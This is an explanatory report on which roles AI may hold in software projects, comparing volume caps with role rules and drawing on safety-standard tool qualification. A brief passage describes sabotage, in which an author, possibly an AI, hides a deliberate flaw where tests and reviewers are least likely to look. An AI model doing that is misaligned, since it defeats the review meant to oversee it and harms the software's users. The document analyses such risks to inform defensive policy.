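# Which Roles in a Software Project AI Should Be Allowed to Occupy

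## The decision, the roles and how faults get through

Artificial intelligence (AI) now suggests features for software projects, writes code and the tests that check it, and comments on changes that people or other AI systems propose. A project can limit AI's output volume or its role. A volume rule, such as "no more than five AI-written changes a month", limits how much AI produces, which can be measured as a share of the code, lines per change or changes per month. A role rule limits which jobs AI does in the project, as in "AI may write tests, but people write the code that ships".

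Partial counts suggest that AI does a large share of software work at the end of 2026, though nobody has an exact figure. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, contributors propose changes through pull requests, which are open for review before anyone accepts them. Amplifying (2026) keeps a daily index of coding agents, AI systems that edit files, run commands and tests, and carry a task through by themselves. It sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests in data up to 1 December and found an agent's mark on 17.8% of them. AI's true share is probably higher, since code that a person copies out of a chatbot carries no mark. Companies report higher shares. AI writes about half the code at the median company, according to vendor data in DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote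 more than 80% of the code added to the AI developer's codebase as of May 2026. OpenAI's president has given a similar figure, which The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026) called ambiguous. Such shares are ambiguous because they count a line that an engineer specified, corrected and accepted the same as a line that nobody read.

The tasks have also grown longer. Anthropic reports that in March 2024 Claude models could do software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that two years later they could do 12-hour tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) adds that such abilities are also getting harder to measure. Ability still varies by task. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 79% of training-run monitoring jobs without help, but only 25% of jobs writing the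 code that serves its models (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

### The path of a change

Suppose a sports club runs a booking site for its courts and wants to refund members who cancel by the same time on the day before their booking. Somebody has to plan where the program will work out the deadline and which library (ready-made code from elsewhere) will handle the dates. AI that helps with this planning is a brainstormer, which offers ideas, designs, explanations or libraries while a person writes the code.

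Then comes the code itself. The core author is whoever writes the code that ships to users, whether a person or an AI system.

Tests come after the code, or sometimes before it. A test runs the code on a chosen input, such as a cancellation at noon on Friday for a court booked for Saturday evening, and compares the result with the correct one. The part of the test that specifies the correct result ("full refund") is the test oracle. AI that writes these tests has the role of test writer.

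The author now opens a pull request, and the project's automatic checks run. A reviewer reads the change and approves it, objects or asks for corrections. Finally, a maintainer, who has authority over the project's code and is responsible for it, merges the change (accepts it into the project). The club's members get it in the next release.

| Role | Step | What AI does there | How a fault can get through |
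|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstormer | Idea | Offers ideas, designs, explanations or libraries | A person builds bad advice into the code |
| Core author | Code | Writes the code that ships | The mistake goes straight into the product |
| Test writer | Tests | Writes the automatic checks | The tests omit the case, or record a wrong result as right |
| Reviewer | Review | Reads the pull request and judges it | The reviewer approves a faulty change |

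The table omits merging because that stays with the maintainer. Some projects also require a human in the loop, meaning that a named person must read, understand and take responsibility for AI output before submitting it.

One tool can hold several of these roles at once. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) describes an agent that takes a plain-language feature request, writes the code, writes and runs the tests, fixes what fails and prepares the pull request. At Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, an automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes before they can merge. A rule therefore has to name the steps it covers, because permitting or forbidding "coding agents" leaves most of the question open.

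### Faults, flaws and sabotage

A fault is anything in the code that makes it behave wrongly. Suppose the core author of the refund feature writes code that counts elapsed hours and refunds anyone who cancels at least 24 hours ahead. This matches the club's wish on most days, but not when the clocks go forward overnight. A member who cancels at 9.30 that Saturday for a 10.00 court on Sunday has met the club's deadline, but only 23 and a half hours ahead, so the program gives no refund. If no test covers that night, this is a silent defect, a fault that passes the project's automatic checks.

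The core author put that fault in. A brainstormer could have done so indirectly, by recommending elapsed hours to a person who then wrote exactly that. A test writer or a reviewer adds nothing to the shipped code and usually does damage by missing a fault somebody else put in. But a wrong test oracle can lead an author to "repair" code that was right, and a reviewer who supplies a replacement line becomes the author of that line. Reviewers can also refuse correct code, called a false rejection, which wastes time but releases no fault.

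The refund mistake is an honest error, while a security flaw is a fault that an attacker could exploit. If the cancellation page takes a booking number from the web address and never checks whose booking it is, any member can cancel anybody's court, even though the refund rule works and passes every test. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) measures separately whether code works and whether it is secure, and examines a program's security only after it passes its functional tests.

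Sabotage is deliberate harm disguised as ordinary work. Leaving out the same check would be sabotage if the author did it on purpose, in a change titled "simplify cancellation", even though the code could be identical. Honest errors occur wherever the author misunderstood something, but a saboteur can choose the spot where tests and reviewers are least likely to look. Catch rates from studies of honest errors are therefore a poor guide to sabotage, and probably too optimistic.

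### A model of released faults

A short piece of arithmetic ties the steps together:

Faults released = changes × share faulty × share missed by tests × share of the remainder missed by review

The numbers that follow are invented and serve only to show how the terms work. A project receives 100 changes, and 20 of them are faulty. Tests catch 60% of the faults, which leaves 8. Review catches half of those, so 4 get through:

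100 × 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 4

Now let one AI model write the code, the tests and the review. Whatever the model misunderstood while coding, it may well misunderstand again while checking. Say these shared blind spots cut the catch rates to 30% for tests and 20% for review:

100 × 0.20 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 11.2

About 11 faults reach users, nearly three times as many, although the author is no worse than before.

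A volume rule affects the first term, the number of changes. Halving that number halves the faults released, from 4 to 2 or from 11 to between 5 and 6, but the project also loses whatever good the rejected changes would have done. A role rule affects the remaining terms. Keeping AI out of core authorship raises or lowers the share of changes that are faulty, depending on whether AI or people make more mistakes at that project's kind of work. Keeping the authoring model out of tests and review affects the share of faults that each one misses. To cut released faults from 11 to 4 by volume alone, the project in the example would have to reject about 64 of its 100 changes, about 51 of them sound.

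The model leaves out a lot. It allows only one fault per change and treats all faults as equally bad. It also treats the terms as independent, although a large number of changes could tire the reviewers and so raise the last term.

### Why two checks can be worth little more than one

The formula uses the share "of the remainder" that the reviewer catches. If a reviewer measured on its own catches 50% of all faults, that figure belongs in the formula only if it does equally well on the faults that the tests let through. If it catches only faults that the tests would have caught anyway, it finds none of the 8 that are left, and all 8 reach users. More generally, *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) states that when two checks share their blind spots, the rate at which both miss a fault approaches the miss rate of one alone, instead of the product of their miss rates. For the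 purposes of a rule, a check is independent if its misses are unrelated to the mistakes of whoever wrote the code.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) gives direct evidence that an AI system's tests lose independence once it has seen its own code. The researchers had five models write programs, kept only the faulty ones, and compared tests the models wrote after the faulty code with tests they wrote from the task description alone. The tests written after the code caught 14% of the faults, while those written from the description caught 25%. That is a loss of over two fifths, close to the halving in the invented example. Both rates are low partly because the researchers discarded the easier faults.

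Using a different model for each job helps less than one might hope. In a classic 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities independently write the same missile-defence program. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the entry test. Across a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together on 429, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs had made the same geometrical mistake, computing the circle that passes through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle that encloses them. Using different agents did not prevent shared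 failures. When two programs from different agents both had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs more than half the time.

Even partial independence between the programs still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took the majority answer, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) suggests that partial independence also helps in review. In its experiment, a review by another developer's model added more than a repeat review by the model that wrote the material, though the other model may simply have been the better reviewer.

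A second model cannot supply knowledge that neither model has. In a small test by Zietsman, four AI reviewers all missed a violation of a medical coding rule in every run because nothing in the code indicated the rule. A prewritten test for the rule caught the violation, although the person who wrote that test knew where the fault was. Similarly, only the sports club knows that "a day before" means the same time on the clock.

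### What kind of study can fill in the terms

In a controlled study, researchers set the conditions and compare cases that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one respect. Konstantinou and colleagues varied whether the model had produced the code before the tests, so they can attribute the gap to that difference. Studies with people should assign the AI tool at random, because otherwise the keenest or most experienced programmers may end up in one group.

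A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. SWE-bench, for example, gives a model a real codebase and a real bug report, and counts the fix as correct if it passes the project's own tests. Researchers use the score to rank models, but a fix with a defect that the tests miss still counts as a success. The benchmark also includes no reviewer and no merge. Researchers can build a controlled study from benchmark tasks by adding a comparison, as Konstantinou and colleagues did.

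Other researchers look back at public code and count its faults. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues collected 220,612 closed pull requests from 489 popular Python projects, 9,428 of them by agents, and compared 2,275 merged changes from agents with the same number from people. The agents' changes led to later bugs about as often as people's, or less often. Unlike a laboratory study, this one examines real work in real projects, but the two groups of changes are not directly comparable. Developers mostly gave the agents repetitive, well-structured tasks, and maintainers had already rejected the changes they disliked. The researchers also identified agents by marks such as a branch name or a co-author line, so unmarked AI code was counted as human.

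Controlled studies have weaknesses too, and Egli and Balebako blame uneven conditions for much of the disagreement over whether people or AI write more secure code. In one comparison of more than 500,000 code samples, the models generated code from descriptions extracted from the finished human code, a different task from the one the people had. In another, one programmer wrote all the human code.

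The age of the data is a further problem. *November Inflection* (2026), an essay on AI-assisted programming, dates a turning point to November 2025, when Anthropic released its model Opus 4.5. The pull-request count of Mazloomzadeh and colleagues ends on the 20th of that month. At Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by another copy of Claude, rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. The share of faulty changes measured on a model from 2024 is therefore not a reliable estimate of today's share and may be far too high. Old catch rates can also mislead. When Zietsman planted textbook mistakes, such as a wrong leap-year rule, Claude found every one in every run.

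Findings about how mistakes relate to each other will probably stay valid longer than error rates. The Pascal programs that students wrote for Knight and Leveson's experiment had failures in common, and forty years later so did agents from competing companies.

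## Rules by output volume

A volume rule can cap AI's share of a codebase, the size of a single change, or the number of changes one contributor may have open at once. Only the cap on AI's share requires knowing which code AI wrote. The other two limits can apply to every contributor alike, and software can check them.

| Rule | What it measures | Who measures it | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
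| Cap on AI's share | AI-written code as a percentage of the codebase | Moderators or maintainers, largely by judgement | Hide the signs of AI use, or dilute the share with other code |
| Limit on the size of a change | Lines added, removed or edited in one pull request | A script | Split one change into several |
| Limit on open changes | Pull requests that one account has open | The hosting site | Use more accounts, or pack more into each pull request |

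### Codeberg's cap on AI's share

In July 2026 the members of Codeberg, a nonprofit that hosts free and open-source software, voted to stop hosting projects that consist mostly of AI-written code. Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl (2026), in *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs*, report 358 votes in favour, 144 against and 14 abstentions, with about half of the active members taking part. (FLOSS is free/libre and open-source software, and LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots and coding agents.)

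Borisov's *Codeberg Git Hosting Platform Bans Projects Mostly Written by Generative AI* quotes a new clause in Codeberg's terms of use that forbids users to share "projects that mostly consist of code written by" generative AI tools such as Claude and OpenAI Codex. The clause's stated reasons are that such projects have unclear copyright status and few safeguards against harmful code. As Borisov points out, it makes no exception for code that a person has since reviewed, and Codeberg has not explained how it will decide what counts as "mostly". Read literally, the clause bans a project with 51% AI-written code even if a developer checked every line, but allows one with 49% even if nobody read the code.

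Many of the announcement's reasons concern the cost of hosting. The crawlers that AI companies use to collect training data request every page on the site, including old versions of files that never changed, and slow the service for everyone. Some projects with one developer and almost no users take up as much storage and computing time as the largest community projects on Codeberg. A type of drive that cost Codeberg €700 a few years ago now costs €3,700, a rise that Greshake Tzovaras and colleagues attribute to AI. They also object to data centres' use of electricity and water, and fear that people will generate throwaway programs for themselves instead of improving shared ones.

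A cap on AI's share addresses only some of this. Crawlers will keep coming and drives will stay expensive whatever Codeberg hosts. A cap would help more with the oversized one-person projects, but a host can measure and limit storage and computing time directly. Members of an association are entitled to decide what their donations pay for, but a project that wants fewer faults in its own code has less to learn from the vote, since almost none of the reasons concern how well the code works.

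Enforcement will depend on the moderators. Codeberg does not plan a mass deletion or much automatic scanning, according to the copy of the announcement on GEO, a website about cooperatives. In its informal guidelines, Codeberg reassures projects with an active community or a substantial history from before LLMs, and maintainers who accepted some AI-written contributions but don't otherwise use AI heavily. It will probably tolerate small experiments and personal scripts. It may no longer welcome projects that agents create autonomously, that depend heavily on LLMs, or that use far more resources than their developers could have needed to do the work by hand.

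Hardly any of these guidelines involve a percentage. An old project with an active community could probably stay even if AI produced more than half of its output, although this would break the clause as worded. A new project with the same share and no users might have to leave.

### Why the share is hard to measure

A day after the announcement, Armin Ronacher, creator of the web framework Flask, objected in *Codeberg Divides* (2026) that he could not reliably assign authorship percentages to many of his own recent projects. A moderator looking at such a project from outside has even less information. Ronacher would have preferred a plain ban on LLM involvement, if that is what Codeberg wants, or rules aimed directly at automated spam and excessive use of resources.

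AI's share depends on how lines are counted, so a better memory would not solve the problem. Suppose the sports club's booking program has 1,000 lines, 600 written by an agent and 400 by a developer. The developer rewrites 150 of the agent's lines and moves another 100, unchanged, into a different file. If each passage belongs to whoever first wrote it, AI's share is still 60%. Git, the system in which most projects record their changes, can show who last changed each line, and by default it attributes both the rewritten and the moved lines to the developer. That puts AI's share at 35%. If the agent then changes the indentation of every line, the same method gives 100%, although the program does what it did before.

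Git's records also show which account submitted a line, but not whether the account's owner copied it from a chatbot. Codeberg complains in its announcement that some contributors now instruct their LLMs to leave no recognisable traces, while others are falsely accused of using AI.

A developer can get under a cap without hiding anything. If the developer copies a human-written library of 500 lines into the club's program, AI's share falls from 60% to 40% (600 lines of 1,500), though every AI-written line is still there. A cap also produces odd decisions about individual changes. A project just below its limit would have to refuse a sound AI-written repair today, but could accept the same repair next week if somebody had added enough human-written code by then.

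### SourceHut's broader ban

SourceHut, a smaller host for open-source projects, changed its terms a month after Codeberg. DeVault (2026), in *Changes to SourceHut's terms of service regarding LLMs*, explains that the staff made the decision after a discussion in which the community broadly supported restrictions. The practical complaints, which resemble Codeberg's, are that heavily AI-generated projects tend to run wasteful automatic checks, grow large, cause outages and then are abandoned. But DeVault calls the decision mainly political and ethical, and objects to AI companies' disregard for open-source licences, their energy use and their treatment of workers. DeVault grants that LLMs find real bugs, including security bugs, and that some programmers find them useful for review.

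SourceHut's new terms make a similar distinction, according to *Goodbye SourceHut* by Hårek, a departing user. From 10 September, they prohibit original content written with LLMs and content that makes LLMs easier to use. SourceHut discourages private use of an LLM to review one's work or answer questions, but allows it. On that description, a single AI-written function breaks SourceHut's terms, while Codeberg would accept it in a project that people otherwise wrote. In effect, SourceHut restricts AI by role, allowing it to review or brainstorm in private but not to write the content, so nobody needs to calculate what share of a project AI wrote.

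Even when the terms set no percentage, users can be unsure what they permit. Hårek used LLMs for tasks such as proofreading and planning migrations, and recognised that some of this was still allowed, but left to avoid having to wonder before every upload whether it broke the rules. SourceHut, like Codeberg, does not intend to search projects for violations and expects users to comply. Such a rule mostly affects people who are honest about their use of AI, because either host is unlikely to catch someone who tells an LLM to hide the signs of its work.

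### Reviewers' time and the size of a change

The best argument for volume limits is that reviewers have little time. A contributor can generate a pull request in seconds, but a reviewer then has to read it, understand it and judge whether it is safe to merge. CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source infrastructure software, published an account from Kyverno, one of its projects, which received 20 pull requests within 15 minutes. One maintainer found the number alone discouraging, before anyone knew whether the changes were any good.

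When reports of security flaws become easy to produce, maintainers have to read more of them to find each real flaw. curl, a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay for such reports. According to Chiang (2026), *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, more than 15% of the reports in earlier years turned out to be real flaws, but from 2025 fewer than 5% did. Maintainers went from reading fewer than seven reports for every real flaw to reading more than 20. curl's author blamed an explosion of low-quality AI output, and the project ended the payments in January 2026.

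If hurried reviewers also miss more, a volume limit reduces released faults by more than it would under the simple model. In the invented project from the previous section, 100 changes contain 8 faults when they reach review. Suppose reviewers would catch half of them with enough time, but only a quarter when rushing through all 100 changes. Six faults then reach users. With 50 changes and enough time for each, 4 faults reach review and 2 reach users, so halving the number of changes cuts released faults by two thirds.

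The best-known evidence that reviewers find less in large changes dates from 2006, when Jason Cohen, whose company sold review software, published an analysis of about 2,500 reviews at the network company Cisco. Reviewers reported fewer faults per line in larger changes, and Cohen advised them to read no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, at under 500 lines an hour. However, nobody knew how many faults the changes contained. Large changes are often repetitive, and some of them may have had fewer faults per line.

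A 2019 experiment by Tobias Baum, Kurt Schneider and Alberto Bacchelli avoided that problem by planting faults. Its 50 participants, mostly professional developers, reviewed one small change and two larger ones, and were significantly more effective on the small one. Because the experiment used only three changes, something other than length may have made the small one easier, but the result agrees with Cohen's.

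A size limit, though, usually leads the author to split the same work into pieces. Marco di Biase and colleagues tested how splitting affects review, also in 2019, with 28 developers and graduate students. Some reviewed a large change whole, and others reviewed the same change in coherent parts. Those who reviewed it in parts raised fewer false alarms but found no more of the faults. The experiment was small and could have missed a modest benefit. None of these three studies involved code written by AI agents, so a limit of 400 lines is at best a reasonable starting point for a project that receives such code.

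A single change can far exceed such a limit. In *To Ban or not to Ban?*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) describe a 19,000-line pull request to Node.js, a JavaScript platform that runs many web servers. A member of the project's technical steering committee submitted it after generating it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. More than 80 developers then signed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions throughout the project. At 500 lines an hour, the fastest pace Cohen considered sensible, one reviewer would need 38 hours to read the change once.

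A 400-line limit would have split it into 48 pull requests without reducing the 38 hours of reading. But the maintainers could have divided the pieces among several reviewers, or rejected the whole design after reading the first few. The limit helps more if it leads the author to leave out whatever the feature can do without. A line count is a crude measure, though, because renaming one function can change thousands of lines that need little thought, and a maintainer would want to exempt such changes by hand.

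The petitioners asked for a ban on AI, which would have blocked this pull request but also any 20-line fix made with the same tool. A size limit would have blocked it without anyone asking how the author wrote it. Reviewers would have had just as much to read if a person had typed all 19,000 lines, though people would submit pull requests that large far less often if they wrote them by hand.

### Limits on open pull requests

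Since 17 June 2026, GitHub has let maintainers limit how many pull requests each outside user may have open in a project, Chiang reports. Users who reach the limit cannot open another until a maintainer merges or closes one of theirs, or they close one themselves. Drafts do not count toward the limit, and maintainers can put trusted contributors on a list of exceptions. In October, GitHub added automatic exemptions for accounts above a chosen age and for people with a chosen number of merged pull requests in the project.

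If all 20 of Kyverno's pull requests had come from one account, a limit of three open pull requests per account would have kept 17 of them out of the queue. The limit does not cap the monthly total, because an agent can open a new pull request as soon as maintainers decide on an earlier one. The contributor can therefore submit only as fast as the maintainers review, which is arguably what a project short of reviewers needs. However, the limit would not stop twenty accounts from opening one pull request each, nor would it have stopped the Node.js change, which was a single pull request from an insider.

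A limit on the number of open pull requests works better with a limit on their size, because the first alone encourages contributors to make each one bigger and the second alone encourages them to open more. With at most three open pull requests of up to 400 lines each, no contributor can have more than 1,200 lines waiting for review, whether a person or an agent wrote them.

Some projects protect their reviewers without setting numerical limits. Kyverno responded to the flood of contributions with a policy requiring contributors to disclose significant AI use and to understand and answer for what they submit. At curl, pull requests never became the problem that security reports did, because nobody spends time on a pull request until it has passed all 200 of the project's automatic checks. The checks filter out broken code without taking up reviewers' time, but a careful reader is still needed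 to find the defects they miss.

Chiang supports limits to curb floods of poor submissions but warns against treating them as a security measure, because attackers have published malicious releases from accounts that projects already trusted. GitHub's exemptions for older accounts and past contributors make sense for saving time, but they would not stop an attacker who has built a good record over time.

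### Five lines of login code and 5,000 of documentation

Suppose an AI system changes five lines in the part of the sports club's site that checks passwords. When the site cannot reach its member database, the new lines let the visitor in instead of refusing. Every test passes, because the database is always available during testing. An attacker who overloads the database can now log in as any member.

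In the same week, the system writes 5,000 lines of help pages that explain in several languages how to book and cancel a court. A mistake in these pages could cost a member a refund, but it would not expose anyone's account, and a maintainer can correct the page in a minute once a member complains.

The login change is one pull request of five lines, far below any sensible limit. In a program of 20,000 lines, it adds 0.025% to AI's share. The help pages run to 5,000 lines, so under a 400-line limit the author has to divide them into 13 pull requests and, with three open at a time, submit them in stages. A cap that counted every line in the project would also give the help pages a thousand times the weight of the login change. Codeberg's clause counts only code and would probably exclude the help pages, but it would not single out the login change either.

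People review short changes well when the fault is visible in the change itself, and a defender of size limits can point to this. Here the five lines don't show the fault. To find it, a reviewer has to know what the rest of the site does with the answer "accepted" and think of an attacker who can make the database fail. A reviewer who has just worked through 13 batches of help pages may also have little patience left for this change.

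The club could fix the rule by exempting documentation and requiring a second reviewer for any change to the login code, however short. Both amendments depend on where the change is and what could go wrong there. The line limit would still keep the queue manageable, but it would no longer determine which code gets the most careful reading.

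## Rules by role

The closest precedent for limiting AI by role is the way engineers who build software for aircraft, cars and industrial plants decide how far to trust their tools. They start from the harm a faulty tool could do. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, could put a fault into the product, while a program that measures how much of the code the tests have exercised could only cause engineers to miss one. Safety standards require engineers to qualify the riskier tools by gathering evidence that each is fit for a particular use.

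### How safety standards classify tools

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for the safety of electronic control systems. Engineers who follow it put each software tool into one of three classes, which EL-Sayed's *IEC 61508* (2024) describes:

- T1 tools produce nothing that could contribute to the running program, directly or indirectly. Examples are a text editor and a design tool that generates no code.
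- T2 tools test or check the program. An error in one can leave a defect undiscovered but cannot create a defect. Static analysis tools, which look for faults in code without running it, belong here.
- T3 tools produce output that can end up in the running program, as an optimising compiler does.

Engineers have to justify their choice of tool in every class. For T3 they also need evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation.

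EL-Sayed criticises this scheme because engineers need no risk analysis for a T1 tool, even where its errors could affect safety, and because the requirements for T2 and T3 tools do not become stricter as the system becomes more dangerous. A draft of the standard's third edition, which The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects in early 2027, addresses the second problem. It sets four levels of confidence, and the level a tool needs depends on what the tool does, how serious the consequences could be and how well its users would notice its errors. Where the consequences are most serious and nobody would notice the tool's errors, a tool that generates code needs level 4 and a tool that checks code needs level 3. Both need only level 1 if users would detect errors directly in the tool's input or output.

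In aviation, the standard DO-178C sets three criteria for tools, and a companion document, DO-330, explains how to qualify them. Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software and could therefore insert an error. Criteria 2 and 3 cover tools that could miss an error but not insert one. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) gives the example of a program that checks whether source code follows the coding standard. Criterion 3 applies if the team relies on the program for that check alone. Criterion 2 applies if the team also uses a tool's result to justify dropping another check.

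The criterion and the importance of the software together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The levels below come from Pothon and Rapita Systems. A failure of level A software could be catastrophic, and the consequences become less severe towards level D.

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
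| Criterion 2: miss an error, and replace another check | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A TQL-1 tool has to meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool 14, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), and nobody has to show how a TQL-5 tool was developed. The required level also depends on how important the software is, so a code generator for level D needs TQL-4, the same as a checking tool that replaces other checks at level A. For the sports club, this suggests that a rule about who may write code should be stricter for the login page than for the help pages.

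Aviation engineers don't have to qualify a tool if they verify its output independently. The Forum explains that most compilers are exempt because the team tests the compiled program anyway. The extra requirements for tools that can insert errors therefore apply only where the team relies on the output without checking it.

The standard for cars, ISO 26262, treats inserting an error and missing one alike. Engineers first determine the tool impact, which is whether a malfunction in the tool could do either. If it couldn't, the tool needs no qualification. Otherwise, they estimate how likely they are to prevent or detect the malfunction. If their confidence is high, the tool gets tool confidence level 1 (TCL1) and needs no qualification. Medium confidence gives TCL2 and anything lower gives TCL3, and engineers have to qualify tools at both of these levels. According to Validas' *Tool qualification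 for high risk AI applications*, however, a team using a TCL1 tool has to verify everything the tool produces by hand.

### Where the AI roles fit

The definitions in these standards were not designed around coding agents, so the placement below is an interpretation.

| AI role | IEC 61508 class | Aviation criterion | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstormer | T1 | None | A person can build its bad advice into the code |
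| Test writer | T2 | 3, or 2 if its tests replace another check | A wrong test oracle can lead an author to break correct code |
| Reviewer | T2 | 3, or 2 if its approval replaces another check | A line it suggests can go into the product |
| Core author | T3 | 1 | No specification determines the right output for every request |

The brainstormer fits these classes worst. T1 excludes tools that contribute to the program directly or indirectly, and an AI that recommends counting elapsed hours for the refund deadline arguably contributes indirectly once a developer follows the advice. If the developer adopts a library it recommends, that library becomes part of the product directly. Yet if the club classed the brainstormer as T1, nobody would have to analyse the risk, which is the gap EL-Sayed complains about.

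The core author clearly belongs in T3, but it is hard to see how anyone would qualify it. A compiler's developers can test it against the language's definition, but an AI model takes requests in ordinary English, and no document defines in advance the correct program for each request. EL-Sayed adds that engineers have to qualify each new version of a tool, while AI companies replace their models every few months.

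Recent writing mostly concerns how to apply the existing rules to AI. LHP, an engineering consultancy, advises car makers to treat the whole AI workflow as a tool and determine its confidence level explicitly instead of assuming TCL1. Its recommendations range from recording where AI was involved to keeping AI out until someone has qualified it for TCL3. Qt's *Axivion for AI powered workflows* says that current generative models cannot meet the standards for tools that verify safety-relevant code. In Qt's product, AI explains findings and suggests what to look at first, but a conventional program does the analysis. Qt has a commercial interest in this claim, since it promotes its analysis engine as working without AI.

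The practical way to avoid having to qualify a code-writing AI is the one already used for compilers. The aviation rules do not require qualification if people independently verify the AI's code as thoroughly as they would any other code. The team then saves time on writing code but not on checking it. If it also uses AI for the checking, it loses the exemption.

### Role rules in open-source projects

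Open-source projects rarely cite these standards, and some set different limits. Fedora, a version of Linux, allows AI in the riskiest role, writing code, but restricts it in a safer one, reviewing code. Brooks's *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* (2025) lets contributors submit AI-written code if they take full responsibility for it. Reviewers may use AI for analysis and suggestions, but it may not be the sole or final judge of a contribution on substantive or subjective matters. The policy also bars using AI to evaluate a person's standing in the community, for example when choosing leaders.

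Fedora's restriction makes sense if the final check matters most. A person has to authorise the acceptance of any code and answer for it, whoever wrote it. But the policy exempts automated tests and other "objective technical validation" from the restriction, without distinguishing tests written by people from tests written by AI. An AI-written test gives a definite pass or fail, but the result is only as reliable as the model's interpretation of what the code should do.

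LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, also lets contributors use AI to write code if they review the output before asking anyone else to. It bans agents that act in the project without human approval and automated reviewers that post comments no person has checked. Review tools are allowed if they are optional and keep a human involved. The one exception is a bot that maintains a set of build files.

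LLVM also forbids using AI on issues labelled "good first issue", which are small, rarely urgent tasks that help newcomers learn the code. AI might well fix these issues correctly, but newcomers wouldn't learn from them, and the project needs new maintainers. The rule restricts AI's role for reasons unrelated to faults, so a study of error rates could neither support nor refute it. The *AI Usage Policy* of webpack, a widely used tool for packaging web code, repeats much of LLVM's text but omits this rule.

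The *AI Usage Policy* of JabRef, a program for managing references, bans fully AI-generated pull requests and allows AI only for assistance, such as understanding existing code or writing out well-known algorithms. A separate file for coding agents, which Yang and colleagues quote, instructs them not to write entire pull requests or submit changes automatically. mvlogics' *AI Usage Policy*, based on JabRef's, lists the permitted uses in more detail. It allows AI to explain code, suggest ways to debug it, run tests and review a contributor's work. The policy also discourages contributors from "having the tool write code for you", which is hard to reconcile with letting it write out an algorithm.

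llama.cpp, a program for running language models on one's own computer, has a similar rule with a similar tension. Its current instructions for agents, on llama.cpp's GitHub page, permit AI assistance only if a person wrote most of the code. Further down, they permit AI to write code when the contributor has already designed the solution, understands the result fully and can debug it alone. A contributor who designs a feature carefully and has AI type all of it breaks the first rule and satisfies the second. The first is really a volume limit inside a role rule, and it brings back the problem of measuring AI's share. The second describes a role that a contributor can recognise while working.

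The maintainers don't want wholly AI-generated pull requests because they have AI tools too and could produce the same work themselves. For the same reason, they close pull requests whose descriptions or replies to reviewers come from AI. They want to talk to someone who knows the code and will still be there to fix it.

The strictest of these rules belongs to stb, a set of small code libraries for C and C++. Open Source Says No, a catalogue of AI bans, checked the rule's wording on 30 October 2026. The project refuses AI-written code and documentation, as well as code or bug reports that AI has reviewed or analysed. In the simple model of released faults, there is little reason to ban AI-reviewed code. If a contributor writes a function by hand, uses AI to look for mistakes and then corrects one by hand, the code has improved, but stb would still reject it. The ban on AI-analysed bug reports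 is easier to defend, since such reports can waste a maintainer's day. A project may also reject AI for reasons unrelated to faults, but then it should not expect the rule to improve its code.

Some projects combine these ideas in other ways. Palaeoverse develops software for palaeontologists, and its *AI policy* accepts AI-written code that the contributor has reviewed and tested, but requires people to do everything else, including opening the pull request and writing the user documentation. The *AI contribution policy* of Graphite, a graphics editor, forbids pull requests written by agents. It lets contributors paste in code from a chatbot after checking each line, but keeps AI in a supporting role by limiting snippets to under 40 lines.

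### How common the rules are

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, looked for AI policies in 1,000 of the most popular active projects on GitHub and found them in only 118. Of these, 60 (51%) welcome AI-assisted contributions and 32 (27%) permit them without encouragement, so 78% allow AI in some form. The other 26 (22%) discourage AI-assisted contributions. Eighty-eight policies (74%) require a human in the loop, and 60 (51%) require contributors to disclose their use of AI.

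The categories are broad. The projects listed as discouraging AI include both Mastodon, a social network that says it does "not encourage" AI-assisted contributions, and PostgREST, a database tool that forbids them. The figure for disclosure may be a little high, because Hora and Robbes list Electron, a framework for desktop programs, among the projects that require disclosure, although its policy only encourages it. We can also learn little about roles from a count of projects that allow AI, because Fedora and LLVM both allow it but restrict different things.

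Yang and colleagues studied fewer projects in more depth. They sorted 67 projects with explicit rules by the reasoning behind the rules:

- 40 projects admit AI-assisted work under special conditions, such as disclosure or proof that the contributor has tested it.
- 14 refuse it, often because its copyright status is uncertain.
- 13 apply the same standards of quality to all contributions and add few rules about AI.

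The groups are not sharply divided. The researchers found a mixture of approaches in 23 of the projects, and they disagreed most often about whether a project belonged in the first group or the third. To build their sample, they started from prominent projects and followed links between policies, so the proportions do not show how common each approach is in open source generally.

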